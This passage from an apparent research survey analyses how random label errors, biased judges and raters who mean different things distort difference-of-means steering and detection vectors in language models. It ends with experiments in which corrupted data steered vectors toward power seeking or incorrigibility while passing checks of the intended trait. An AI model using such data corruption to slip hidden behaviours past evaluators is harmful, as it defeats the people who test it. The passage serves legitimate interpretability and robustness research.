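In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) uses the same factor for regressions on labels from language models and credits it to a 1973 paper by the econometrician Dennis Aigner. If the classes are balanced and the rater errs at rate $r$ in both, the factor is $1-2r$. An error rate of 0.2 leaves 60% of the length, and a rate above 0.5 reverses the direction. At 0.5 nothing is left, which is why the control vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues built by flipping labels at random had so little effect.

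For rare traits, random label errors shrink the difference of means much more than the error rates suggest. Farahat had a language model label job postings as remote or not, and compared its labels with the employers' own entries. In the group of postings where remote work was rarest, the model wrongly flagged only 10 of 3,502 non-remote postings as remote, a false-positive rate of 0.3%. But it flagged only 26 postings in all, so 38% of its positive labels were wrong. About 1% of its negative labels were wrong too, which makes the factor 0.60, the same as a 20% error rate gives with balanced classes. The measured pay gap in that group shrank further, to about a third of the true one, mainly because the errors were not random and the model tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs.

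A shorter vector weakens steering if a researcher adds $\alpha v$ with a fixed $\alpha$, but not if they first rescale the vector to a standard length, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that mislabelling affected steering without changing the vector's angle much, which is what a loss of length would produce.

Random label errors affect detection a little more, because a detector also needs a threshold. Suppose a researcher puts the threshold halfway between the two labelled means. If errors are random and occur in the shares found in Farahat's rarest group, the threshold lies about a third of the way from the true negative mean to the true positive one, so the detector flags too much. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves a similar result for linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts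 the difference of means for the spread of the data. When both classes are normally distributed and have the same random error rate, below one half, the fitted boundary is parallel to the best one, but its position is wrong except by coincidence if the classes are unbalanced.

Raters probably make more errors on borderline responses than on clear ones, which breaks the assumption that errors depend only on the true class. This changes the shrinkage factor but doesn't necessarily change the direction. If the activations in the two classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the average activation of equally borderline responses shifts only along $v$ as the responses become more or less borderline. Errors that depend only on how borderline a response is therefore still leave $\tilde v$ parallel to $v$. Errors that depend on another feature of the response, such as its length,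 can change the direction no matter how many responses there are.

### From kappa to length

Researchers rarely know a rater's true error rate, but they often report kappa. Take two raters who label balanced classes, with the same error rate $r$ and independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $p_o = (1-r)^2 + r^2$. Each uses the positive label half the time, so $p_e = 1/2$. Then

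$$\kappa = \frac{(1-r)^2 + r^2 - \tfrac12}{\tfrac12} = (1-2r)^2$$

*Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) gives a general formula for true yes-or-no classes that reduces to this one. The length factor is $1-2r$, so under these assumptions it equals the square root of kappa. The table applies this to four of the human–human kappas from the previous section and to 0.36, which corresponds to an error rate of 0.2. The last column comes from the sample-size result derived below.

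| Kappa | Implied error rate | Length left | Responses needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.06 | 87% | 1.3 times |
| 0.54 | 0.13 | 73% | 1.9 times |
| 0.43 | 0.17 | 66% | 2.3 times |
| 0.36 | 0.20 | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 0.24 | 0.26 | 49% | 4.2 times |

If all disagreement were random, even a kappa of 0.43, the level the student raters of manipulation reached, would be tolerable. The direction would be a third shorter, and a bit more than twice as many responses would make up for the lost precision.

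But the disagreement may not be random, and comparing kappas can sometimes reveal this. If two raters have different error rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, the same calculation gives $\kappa = (1-2r_1)(1-2r_2)$, the product of their two length factors. In Huang and colleagues' flattery labels, the annotators' kappa of 0.76 implies a factor of about 0.87 for each person, and the judges' kappas of 0.68 to 0.82 imply factors of roughly 0.82 to 0.91. If the errors were random and independent, the kappa between people and judges would be 0.72 to 0.79, well above the observed 0.33 to 0.44. This is a rough check because only 20 responses had human labels, but random errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

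The square-root rule also fails for rare traits. In one of Kraemer's examples, raters are right 95% of the time in both classes, but only 5% of cases are positive. Out of 1,000 responses, such a rater would correctly flag 47 or 48 and wrongly flag about as many, so half of the positive labels would be wrong. Kappa is 0.45, so the rule gives a direction with 67% of its original length, but the direction keeps only about half. With balanced classes, the same raters would have a kappa of 0.81 and the direction would keep 90% of its length. To predict the length for a rare trait, a researcher should therefore estimate $q_+$ and $q_-$ directly, by checking samples of the positive and negative labels.

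Many evaluative traits may have no sharp true class. Kraemer's more general model doesn't assume one, and gives each case a probability that a randomly drawn rating will be positive. If activations change linearly with that probability, the observed difference in means equals kappa times the difference in activations between a response that every rater would call wise and one that no rater would, so its direction is again unchanged. The factor is kappa rather than its square root because the comparison is with unanimous cases, not with the averages of two true classes.

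### What happens with a limited number of responses

A direction estimated from $n$ responses per class differs from the true one by chance, because each response's activation reflects its topic, wording and much else besides the trait. Write the total variance of the estimated difference, summed over all coordinates, as $\frac{c}{n}\lVert v\rVert^2$. The constant $c$ measures how much responses within a class vary relative to the squared length of the true direction. Random label errors mix the two classes, which adds variance only along $v$ itself and so doesn't tilt the estimate. The sampling variance in all the other directions stays as it was, but the signal is now $(1-2r)v$. If the variance is spread over many dimensions, nearly all of it is perpendicular to $v$, and the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true direction is

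$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{c}{n(1-2r)^2}}}$$

The errors have the same effect on the angle as replacing $n$ with $n(1-2r)^2$, which equals $n\kappa$ in the balanced case. A researcher then needs $1/\kappa$ times as many responses to reach the same accuracy as with perfect labels.

Suppose, for illustration, that $c = 20$. A typical response then lies about three times the length of $v$ from its class mean.

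| Error rate | Cosine with 100 responses per class | Responses per class for a cosine of 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 156 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 278 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 625 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 2,500 |

As the error rate rises, the number of responses needed to restore the angle to its error-free value grows slowly at first and then steeply. An error rate of 0.1 requires 1.5 times as many responses, and an error rate of 0.4 requires 25 times as many.

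The same factor appears in related problems. Kraemer shows that a test of association between two unreliable classifications needs about $N/(\kappa_1\kappa_2)$ subjects to match the power of a test with $N$ subjects and reliable classifications. *Classification with imperfect training labels* shows that, for nearest-neighbour classifiers, random label errors multiply the variance by $(1-2r)^{-2}$ and leave the leading bias term unchanged.

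El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied a ridge classifier (a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights) when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. This setting is relevant to trait directions, which have thousands of dimensions and are often extracted from only hundreds of responses. They found that random errors shrink the classifier's average score on each class, but part of its variance does not shrink with it. A standard correction that uses the known error rates restores the average score but amplifies the variance. Similarly, dividing a difference of means by $1-2r$ restores its length but does not correct its direction. More data corrects the direction but does not restore the length. Farahat notes the same limit for regression coefficients, where labelling ten times as many records does not reduce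 the shrinkage.

A researcher can check how much sampling has changed a direction, without knowing $c$ or $r$, by splitting the responses at random into two halves, computing a direction from each, and taking the cosine between them. With $n'$ responses per class in each half, the expected cosine is about $1/\big(1 + c/(n'(1-2r)^2)\big)$. A low cosine means that the direction is noisy, but it doesn't show whether the noise comes from the raters or the responses.

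The formula also gives a baseline for comparing raters. Suppose two people label the same responses with equal, independent random errors. Both directions then share some of the chance variation in the responses, and under the same assumptions their expected cosine is

$$\cos \approx \frac{\kappa\,(1 + c/n)}{\kappa + c/n}$$

With $c = 20$, $n = 100$ and $r = 0.2$, the cosine is 0.77. The directions differ this much even though both raters mean the same thing by the trait. With 1,000 responses per class, the cosine would be 0.97. So a modest cosine between two raters' directions is evidence that they understand the trait differently only if it is well below what random errors would produce at that sample size.

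### Several raters or more responses

The table continues the example with $c = 20$ and shows how much a majority vote helps when raters err independently 20% of the time.

| Raters per response | Error rate of the majority | Length left | Cosine with 100 responses per class | Responses per class for 0.91 | Labels per class for 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.80 | 278 | 278 |
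| 3 | 0.10 | 79% | 0.87 | 159 | 478 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 88% | 0.89 | 128 | 640 |

Having three raters label each response recovers more than half of the accuracy lost to label errors. But when new responses are easy to get, labeling more responses once each is more efficient, because 278 single labels give the same accuracy as 478 labels in groups of three. In most work on trait directions, a model can generate responses for almost nothing, so extra raters are hard to justify on accuracy alone. They make more sense when responses are scarce, as with real conversations in which manipulation is rare. Using several raters is also the only way to measure how much they disagree, but a sample of the responses is enough for that.

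The researcher can also skip the vote and weight each response by the share of raters who called it positive. Kraemer shows that, with these shares, the previous section's pooling formula for the reliability of an average of several ratings holds approximately for kappa. For three raters with a kappa of 0.36, the formula gives a reliability of 0.63, which implies the same 159 responses per class as the majority vote.

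All of this assumes independent errors, so three runs of the same model judge do not count as three raters.

### The unhinged loss

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, arrived at the difference of means while looking for a classifier that random label errors would not harm. They considered symmetric noise, where every label flips with the same probability $r < 1/2$. Write the label as $y = +1$ or $-1$ and let the classifier score a response by $s = w \cdot a$. A loss function sets the penalty for each score, and training looks for the $w$ with the lowest average penalty. Their unhinged loss is

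$$\ell(y,s) = 1 - ys$$

The more familiar hinge loss stops at zero once an example is safely on the right side. The unhinged loss keeps falling below zero, so the classifier earns as much for pushing a correct example further out as it loses for pushing a wrong one. Since $w$ could then grow forever, the researchers add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

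$$w^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}E[ya] = \frac{1}{\lambda}\big(p\mu_+ - (1-p)\mu_-\big)$$

With balanced classes, this is the difference of means divided by $2\lambda$. Symmetric noise turns $E[ya]$ into $(1-2r)E[ya]$, so the best $w$ keeps its direction and every response stays on the same side of the boundary. Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling and added constants, this loss is the only convex one that ranks all possible classifiers in the same order under clean and noisy labels.

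The direction $w^*$ depends on the balance of the classes. If only 10% of responses show the trait, $w^*$ is proportional to $0.1\mu_+ - 0.9\mu_-$, which mostly points away from the average negative response and may have little to do with the trait. Subtracting the overall mean from every activation first fixes this and gives $2p(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. An ordinary difference of means doesn't need this correction because it averages each group separately, and the covariance argument shows that it also works when the two classes have different error rates. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) gives a related result for classifiers. When the error measure weights both classes equally, the classifier that minimises it on corrupted labels also minimises it on clean ones.

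Logistic regression, another common way to find a direction, has no such guarantee. Its loss splits into two parts:

$$\ln(1+e^{-ys}) = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+e^{s}) + \ln(1+e^{-s})\big] - \tfrac12\,ys$$

The bracket is the same whichever label the response has, so the labels affect the average loss only through $E[ya]$. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) establishes this property for a family of losses that includes the logistic, square and unhinged losses. Random errors shrink the last term, the label term, but don't change the bracket. With the unhinged loss, the label term is opposed only by a penalty that depends on the length of $w$ and not its direction, so a weaker label term makes $w$ shorter without turning it. In logistic regression, the opposing term depends on how the activations are spread, and its shape changes with the length of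 $w$, so the best $w$ can change direction when the label term weakens.

In the worst case, random label errors turn the direction found by logistic regression a long way. Long and Servedio proved a theorem about this in 2010 and restate it in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021). For any error rate between 0 and one half, and any loss in a class that includes the logistic loss, there is a dataset of three points that a straight line separates perfectly, yet minimising the loss on noisy labels gives a classifier that is wrong half the time. Van Rooyen and colleagues simulated data of this kind with 800 training examples and found that at 40% label noise the hinge loss had an average error of 0.42, while the unhinged loss had an error of zero. The points were chosen to make these losses fail, so the theorem does not imply that logistic regression usually fails on activations. Van Rooyen and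 colleagues also show that a strong enough penalty on $w$ pushes logistic regression towards the unhinged solution, so a heavily penalised version gets most of the unhinged loss's protection against label noise.

Robustness here means only that a method does no worse with noisy labels than with clean ones. Long and Servedio constructed another three-point dataset, also perfectly separable, on which the unhinged loss is wrong half the time even when every label is correct. The unhinged loss can also do poorly on real data, though less severely. On one of van Rooyen and colleagues' datasets, its error with clean labels was 0.19, against 0.05 for the hinge loss, and it had the lower error only when 20% of the labels were wrong (0.19 against 0.21). So if a difference of means from thousands of balanced responses separates a trait badly, random label errors are unlikely to be the cause, because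 perfect labels would have given nearly the same direction.

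## What systematic bias and differing meanings do to a difference of means

If a judge labels responses partly by their length, the direction extracted from its labels points partly towards length, and collecting more of its labels does not remove this bias. Raters who use a trait word for different properties also change the direction, while raters who only use different thresholds for the same property mostly don't. Most of this again follows from algebra, supported in places by experiments on other kinds of labels.

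### How far a biased judge tilts the direction

Because the difference of means is proportional to the covariance of label and activation, it picks up every feature that the label follows. Suppose a response has a trait strength $T$ and a length $L$, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and uncorrelated. Suppose too that the activation is

$$a = T\,u_T + L\,u_L + e$$

where $u_T$ and $u_L$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and $e$ is everything unrelated to the labels. Then

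$$\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde y,a) = \operatorname{Cov}(\tilde y,T)\,u_T + \operatorname{Cov}(\tilde y,L)\,u_L$$

For fixed $u_T$ and $u_L$, the angle depends only on the ratio of the two covariances. If the labels covary with the trait at strength 1 and with length at strength 0.5, the direction is $u_T + 0.5\,u_L$. It is tilted from the true trait direction by $\arctan 0.5$, or about 27 degrees, which gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$. If length moved the activation twice as far per standard deviation as the trait did, the same labels would give a tilt of 45 degrees.

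A few errors can tilt the direction if they depend on length. In an earlier example, a judge mislabelled the five shortest of 50 manipulative replies and the five longest of 50 others. If lengths follow the same normal distribution in both classes, the judge's labels covary with length 0.44 times as strongly as with the trait, and the tilt is 24 degrees. The two people in that example made the same number of errors, but at random, so their errors would not tilt the direction.

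Each unit of steering with the 27-degree vector moves the activation 0.89 units along the trait and 0.45 along length. If the same judge then scores the steered text, and its scores follow $T + 0.5L$, each unit raises the score by $0.89 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 1.12$. A unit of steering along the true trait direction raises it by only 1, so the tilted vector would appear 12% more effective than the correct one.

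Perfectly accurate labels can cause the same problem if the trait and another feature occur together in the texts. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, measured an extreme case. They asked a small Llama model whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and it answered "entailment" nearly every time. They built a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation for its failures from the mean for its successes. Success and failure were almost perfectly confounded with which of the two answers the model gave, so the vector mostly captured the answer. Vectors built this way raised accuracy to 100% in all four model families tested when applied only to the contradiction problems. But when they applied the small Llama model's vector to problems it had already mastered, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%,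 because the model now called valid inferences contradictions. To check whether a vector has captured another feature, a researcher should test it on cases where either the trait or the suspected feature is present without the other.

Researchers can reduce confounding in the texts by comparing two answers to the same prompt, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) recommends. This removes differences of topic but not the judge's bias, because the two answers can still differ in length and the judge may pick the longer one as the positive example.

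Steering may be unreliable even when the dataset is balanced. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) used multiple-choice questions and split the positive answers evenly between options A and B. On some datasets, incidental features such as the letter of the positive option still explained much of the variation in how well steering worked. Balancing a feature removes it from the covariance, but the model's response to the vector can still depend on that feature.

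### More labels from the same judge

Extra data reduces the chance variation in a direction and leaves the tilt alone. Let $b$ be the length component divided by the trait component. With the notation of the previous section, the cosine between the estimated and the true direction becomes

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + b^2 + \dfrac{c}{n(1-2r)^2}}}$$

Only the last term shrinks as $n$ grows. The table compares two judges that are each wrong on 20% of responses, again with $c = 20$. One judge errs at random, while the other's errors correlate with response length strongly enough to give $b = 0.5$.

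| Responses per class | Random errors | Errors that follow length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.997 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.89 |

With 100 responses, the two judges look similar, and most of the inaccuracy comes from the small sample. With 10,000, nearly all the remaining inaccuracy comes from the second judge's bias. Splitting the responses in half and comparing the directions from the two halves would not reveal this bias, because it affects both in the same way.

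*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* reports a corresponding pattern in deliberately corrupted data. Coordinated corruption systematically changed the vector's angle, while random corruption and mislabelling did not.

Theoretical results for classifiers are similar, with one exception. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that when the chance of a wrong label varies from item to item, learning from noisy labels requires either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, identify one assumption that suffices. If every item is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one, and its error rate does not depend on its class, the best possible classifier is the same for noisy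 and clean labels.

This guarantee offers little help with a trait direction because, as Menon and colleagues point out, it generally fails for classifiers restricted to a linear form, and a difference of means is linear. A model judge that mislabels the same long reply on every run also breaks the guarantee's assumption, because that reply never gets the right label.

### Errors on borderline responses

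Errors on borderline responses shorten the vector without turning it if those responses are just weaker examples of the same thing. Menon and colleagues derive a formula for the unhinged loss that also covers other cases, and with balanced classes it applies to the difference of means. Write $y = \pm 1$ for the true label and $f(x)$ for the chance that a rater mislabels response $x$. The direction is then proportional to

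$$E\big[(1 - 2f(x))\,y\,a(x)\big]$$

A response that raters always label correctly gets a weight of 1, while one they label correctly half the time gets a weight of 0 and drops out.

The direction changes if borderline responses show the trait differently from clear ones. The students who labelled conversations for *SELF-PERCEPT* recognised manipulation through anger fairly easily but had trouble with feigned innocence. Suppose that half of the manipulative responses in a balanced dataset use anger and half use feigned innocence, and that the two shift the activation equally far in perpendicular directions. The true manipulation direction is then 45 degrees from each. If raters recognise only a random half of the feigned innocence and label everything else correctly, the estimated direction is 11 degrees from anger and 34 degrees from the true direction. Steering against the estimated direction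 would mostly suppress angry manipulation.

The direction can also tilt if raters consistently resolve hard cases the same way. Suppose a fifth of the responses in each class are borderline, and all of these are gentle in tone. If raters label them positive or negative at random with equal odds, both labelled groups contain the same number of gentle responses, and tone cancels out of the difference of means. If raters give them all the benefit of the doubt, every gentle response goes into the negative group. The direction then tilts 22 degrees away from gentleness, provided tone moves the activation as far as the trait does.

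It therefore matters a lot whether hard cases have features in common, and there is some evidence that they do. Reidsma and op den Akker (2008), in *Exploiting 'Subjective' Annotations*, studied annotations of whom each speaker was addressing in recorded meetings. The annotators disagreed much more when the speaker wasn't looking at anyone. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, likewise argue that certain combinations of features tend to make an item hard, so hard items form clusters.

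A companion paper, *Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009), examines how much coin-toss labels on hard items harm a classifier's performance on easy ones. For a classifier that minimises the number of training errors, the worst-case harm shrinks as the dataset grows. With 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, about 1% of the easy items could be misclassified. For the voted perceptron algorithm, the harm can stay constant however large the dataset is. The perceptron result assumes a simplified model in which the classifier's direction is fixed and only its threshold moves, so it applies more directly to detecting a trait than to steering.

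### Raters who draw the line in different places

Two raters who differ only in how strict they are should get the same direction if the activation changes in proportion to the strength of the trait. Suppose wisdom scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A rater who calls a response wise above 40 gets groups with average scores of 70 and 20, and a rater who sets the threshold at 70 gets averages of 85 and 35. Both pairs of averages are 50 points apart, so the two vectors have the same length and direction.

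The raters' detectors would still differ. If each detector's threshold is halfway between its two group means, the first rater's detector flags responses that score above 45, and the second's flags those above 60. If the scores aren't evenly spread, the two differences of means also differ in length.

Strict and lenient raters' labels give different directions if strong cases of a trait differ from mild ones in kind, not only in strength. For example, mild sycophancy might be mostly warmth, and strong sycophancy mostly agreement with false claims. A strict rater's positives would then contain more agreement with false claims than a lenient rater's, and the strict rater's direction would point more towards it. The assumption that a trait varies only in strength is more plausible for a narrow trait than for a broad one like wisdom.

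### Raters who mean different things

If two groups of raters apply the same word to different properties, each group's labels define a direction of their own. Suppose one randomly chosen rater labels each response, and that this rater belongs to group A with probability $w$ and to group B otherwise. The pooled labels then give

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde y,a) = w\operatorname{Cov}(y_A,a) + (1-w)\operatorname{Cov}(y_B,a)$$

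The pooled direction is a weighted average of the two groups' directions. Scoring each response by the share of raters who called it positive gives the same average.

A majority vote gives more weight to the larger group. The table assumes that the groups' directions are perpendicular and equally long, that both groups use the label equally often, and that members of a group always agree. Each vote comes from five raters drawn at random.

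| Share of raters in A and B | Averaging: cosine with A | Averaging: cosine with B | Majority of five: cosine with A | Majority of five: cosine with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.998 | 0.06 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With an even split, the pooled direction is 45 degrees from what either group means. With an 80/20 split, it is close to what the larger group means, and averaging the labels keeps a little of the smaller group's meaning. Voting is a good way to remove random errors, but it also removes almost all of the smaller group's meaning. If the same five people label every response and four of them belong to group A, the vote follows group A every time and group B contributes nothing.

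The averaged direction can even point away from what the smaller group means when the two groups' directions partly oppose each other. The directions that Ha and colleagues found for interpretations and explorations had cosines of roughly −0.5 with each other. If 80% of raters used "empathy" for one of these and 20% for the other, the averaged direction would have a cosine of 0.97 with the first and −0.28 with the second. Steering towards it would reduce what the smaller group means by "empathy". At a cosine of −0.5, this happens whenever the smaller group makes up less than a third of the raters.

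The weights depend on how often each group applies the word, as well as on the group's size. Each group's covariance is its difference of means multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses it calls positive. Suppose the groups are equally large, but A applies the word to half of the responses and B to only 5%. If their directions are perpendicular and equally long, the pooled direction has a cosine of 0.98 with A's and 0.19 with B's. People who rarely call a response "manipulative" would therefore have very little influence on a pooled manipulation direction.

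There is evidence that a learning algorithm can pick up one annotator's understanding of a label. Reidsma and op den Akker trained classifiers on different annotators' labels for utterances beginning with "yeah", which can signal agreement or merely attention. According to Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's summary, a classifier tended to agree much better with the annotator whose labels it was trained on than with another annotator. The study did not use language-model activations, but its result makes it plausible that different raters' labels would give different trait directions.

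### Why kappa cannot identify the cause

Two raters can have the same kappa in all of these situations. Each row of the table describes a pair with a kappa of 0.44, and the cosines are for unlimited data.

| How the two raters differ | Cosine between their directions |
|---|---|
| Each mislabels 17% of responses at random | 1 |
| Both toss a coin on 56% of responses, which have nothing else in common | 1 |
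| One draws the line at 40 and the other at 70 on an evenly spread scale | 1 |
| They label different properties that often occur together | 0.74 |
| One is always right, and the other's errors (28% of responses) all follow length | 0.55 |

The fourth row assumes that the two properties move the activation equally far in perpendicular directions. Because the properties often occur together, each rater's positives also have much of the property the other rater is looking for, which brings the two raters' directions closer together. Perpendicular directions like those in the previous table would be more typical of groups that agree only at chance level. The last row assumes, as before, that length moves the activation as far as the trait does.

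The second row uses the model of Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in which annotators always agree on easy items and toss coins on hard ones. Kappa then estimates the share of easy items. Annotators also agree on some hard items, because two coin tosses often match. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that if two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and have a kappa of 0.8, up to 125 of the 900 agreements could be coin tosses.

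Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, used simulations to show why it matters whether disagreement is random or patterned. Computational linguists often treated a kappa of 0.8 as proof that labels were good enough, and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and a true label out of five, and varied how strongly the two were related. They then corrupted the labels to produce 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. In one set of simulations the annotators made random errors, and in the other they overused the rarest label. Reidsma and Carletta trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items against both the corrupted and the true labels.

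When the errors were random, the network scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, and it tolerated very low kappas. When annotators overused a label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappas it therefore scored better against the corrupted labels than against the true ones. This falsely high score appeared below a kappa of about 0.55 when feature and label were very strongly related. With a moderate or strong relationship, it began at kappas the field considered tolerable, and with a weak one it could occur even above 0.8.

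Overusing a label harms a difference of means less than it harms this network. If a rater calls too many responses manipulative, but regardless of their other features, the errors depend only on the true class, and the vector gets shorter without changing direction. As with the network, though, the method can falsely appear to succeed. A researcher who tests a direction with the judge that labelled the data will overestimate it, as the length-biased judge overrated its own tilted vector by 12%.

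Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are related. This works with five labels but not with two, because annotators who disagree on a yes-or-no question always give opposite labels.

For a trait direction, a researcher could instead take the mean activation of the responses that only rater A flagged and subtract the mean for those that only rater B flagged. If both raters make random errors at the same rate, the two sets contain the same mix of responses, and the difference is zero apart from sampling error. If B is biased towards flagging longer responses, the difference points towards shorter responses. If the raters differ only in how readily they flag responses, one of the sets is empty. The comparison won't reveal a bias that both raters share, since a shared bias makes them agree more.

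A kappa of 0.44 fits every row of the table, so estimating how labels are corrupted from agreement alone requires assuming a type of error first. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, are more optimistic about agreement statistics and propose using them to estimate the corruption.

Comparing activations also cannot distinguish a biased judge from a rater who understands the trait differently. Suppose a rater prefers longer replies because they think wise advice has to be thorough, while a model judge prefers length for no good reason. If both label the same responses as wise, their labels produce the same direction, and neither the labels nor the activations show whether either is biased.

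## Experiments that corrupt the labels on purpose

Researchers can study known label errors by corrupting a chosen share of labels they trust. Cullen Anderson, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues did this for *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. Steering still mostly worked with up to 10–20% of the data corrupted. Beyond that, swapped labels weakened steering by shortening the steering vector, while data for a different behaviour changed the vector's direction and could introduce that behaviour.

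### Three kinds of bad data

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The six behaviours came from Anthropic's evaluation datasets: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, showing a survival instinct, and resisting correction (incorrigibility). Each dataset had 1,000 questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The researchers computed a difference of means from 800 pairs and tested it on the other 200.

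They then corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs in one of three ways: replacing them with strings of random characters of similar length, swapping the two answers within a pair, or substituting pairs from one of the other five datasets. They ran each test three times, with a new random choice of pairs each time.

The steering score is the average difference between the model's logits for the two answers, where a logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token. The researchers also measured the corrupted vector's cosine similarity to the clean vector and its projected length, which is how far it extends along the clean vector. They tuned the steering strength on the clean vector and kept it fixed for the corrupted ones, so a shorter vector steered less.

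One formula covers all three corruptions. If a share $\eta$ of the pairs is replaced, the new difference of means is

$$\tilde v = (1-\eta)\,v + \eta\,u$$

where $u$ is the difference of means among the replacements. Swapping the answers makes $u = -v$ on average, which gives the factor $1-2\eta$, the same as for random label errors. Random text has the same mean on both sides, so $u = 0$ and the factor is only $1-\eta$. With another behaviour's data, $u$ is that behaviour's own direction.

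The table applies the formula to 30% corruption. It assumes unlimited data and equally long vectors for the two behaviours. The cosines between clean behaviour vectors are those Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues report for Llama.

| Replacement for 30% of the pairs | Projected length | Cosine with the clean vector | Cosine with the other behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 70% | 1 | – |
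| The same pairs, swapped | 40% | 1 | – |
| Incorrigibility, in data for coordination | 50% | 0.91 | −0.67, −0.31 |
| Power seeking, in data for immediate rewards | 66% | 0.91 | −0.12, 0.30 |
| Power seeking, in data for coordination | 94% | 0.98 | 0.80, 0.90 |

### Random text and swapped labels

Random text had little effect on steering for most models and behaviours. The cosine with the clean vector barely changed, and the projected length shrank.

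Swapped labels did more harm than random text. For most behaviours, steering weakened considerably once more than 20% of the pairs were swapped. The cosine changed even less than with random text, but the projected length fell much further. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues plot the lengths without stating values. The order of the lengths matches the prediction for 30% corruption, which is a factor of 0.4 for swapped labels and 0.7 for random text, but the factors themselves can't be checked.

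The shortening itself is close to an arithmetical necessity. If $\bar d_S$ is the average difference within the swapped pairs, the corrupted vector is exactly

$$\tilde v = v - 2\eta\,\bar d_S$$

When the swapped pairs are chosen at random, $\bar d_S$ equals $v$ on average, so the swaps scale the vector by $1-2\eta$. The experiment also shows how the model behaves with the shorter vector. At 20% swaps the vector should have lost 40% of its length, but steering still mostly worked, so the score apparently doesn't fall in proportion to length.

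Swapping labels can also turn the vector by chance, because any particular set of pairs differs somewhat from the rest. With 800 pairs and the variability assumed in earlier examples ($c = 20$), the expected cosine with the clean vector would be 0.98 at 20% swaps and 0.79 at 40%. The measured vectors seem to have turned less than that, which suggests that the differences within these pairs vary less than assumed. This is plausible because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. Unpaired free-text responses would probably vary more, so the same share of wrong labels would turn the vector further.

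Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues conclude that swapped labels would have almost no effect on steering if the steering strength were retuned. Even without retuning, steering tolerated a fair amount of random error. If all disagreement between raters were random, most of the human–human kappas reported earlier would correspond to error rates of 20% or less. The main exception is the kappa of 0.24 for forecasters' reasoning.

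### Data for another behaviour

Pairs from another behaviour's dataset changed the vector's angle as well as its length, pulling it towards that behaviour. The effect depended on how the two behaviours were related. When their clean vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions, as with coordination and incorrigibility, steering towards the intended behaviour weakened and steering towards the other strengthened. In a minority of cases with Mistral and OLMo, the intended behaviour weakened but the other did not increase.

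When the two vectors pointed in similar directions, the changes were smaller and less regular. Some mixtures even improved steering towards the intended behaviour, perhaps because examples of several related behaviours generalise better, but the other behaviour still increased.

The formula helps explain why small amounts of such data do little damage. With incorrigibility in the coordination data, the vector should turn about 13 degrees at 20% corruption and 42 degrees at 40%. In a separate test, the researchers turned vectors directly by adding artificial activations in a random direction. Steering got weaker as the angle grew, but results varied a lot between runs, and some turned vectors steered better than the original. The researchers infer that steering works within a cone of directions around the clean vector.

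The results were similar when the researchers counted how often the model chose the answer that showed the behaviour. They also had a model judge score free-text answers from 0 to 10. These scores were noisier but broadly agreed with the logit scores. Corrupting the labels barely affected accuracy on a 100-question test of general knowledge. A researcher who checks only the intended trait and general ability could therefore miss a second behaviour in the vector.

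### Averages that leave out distant responses

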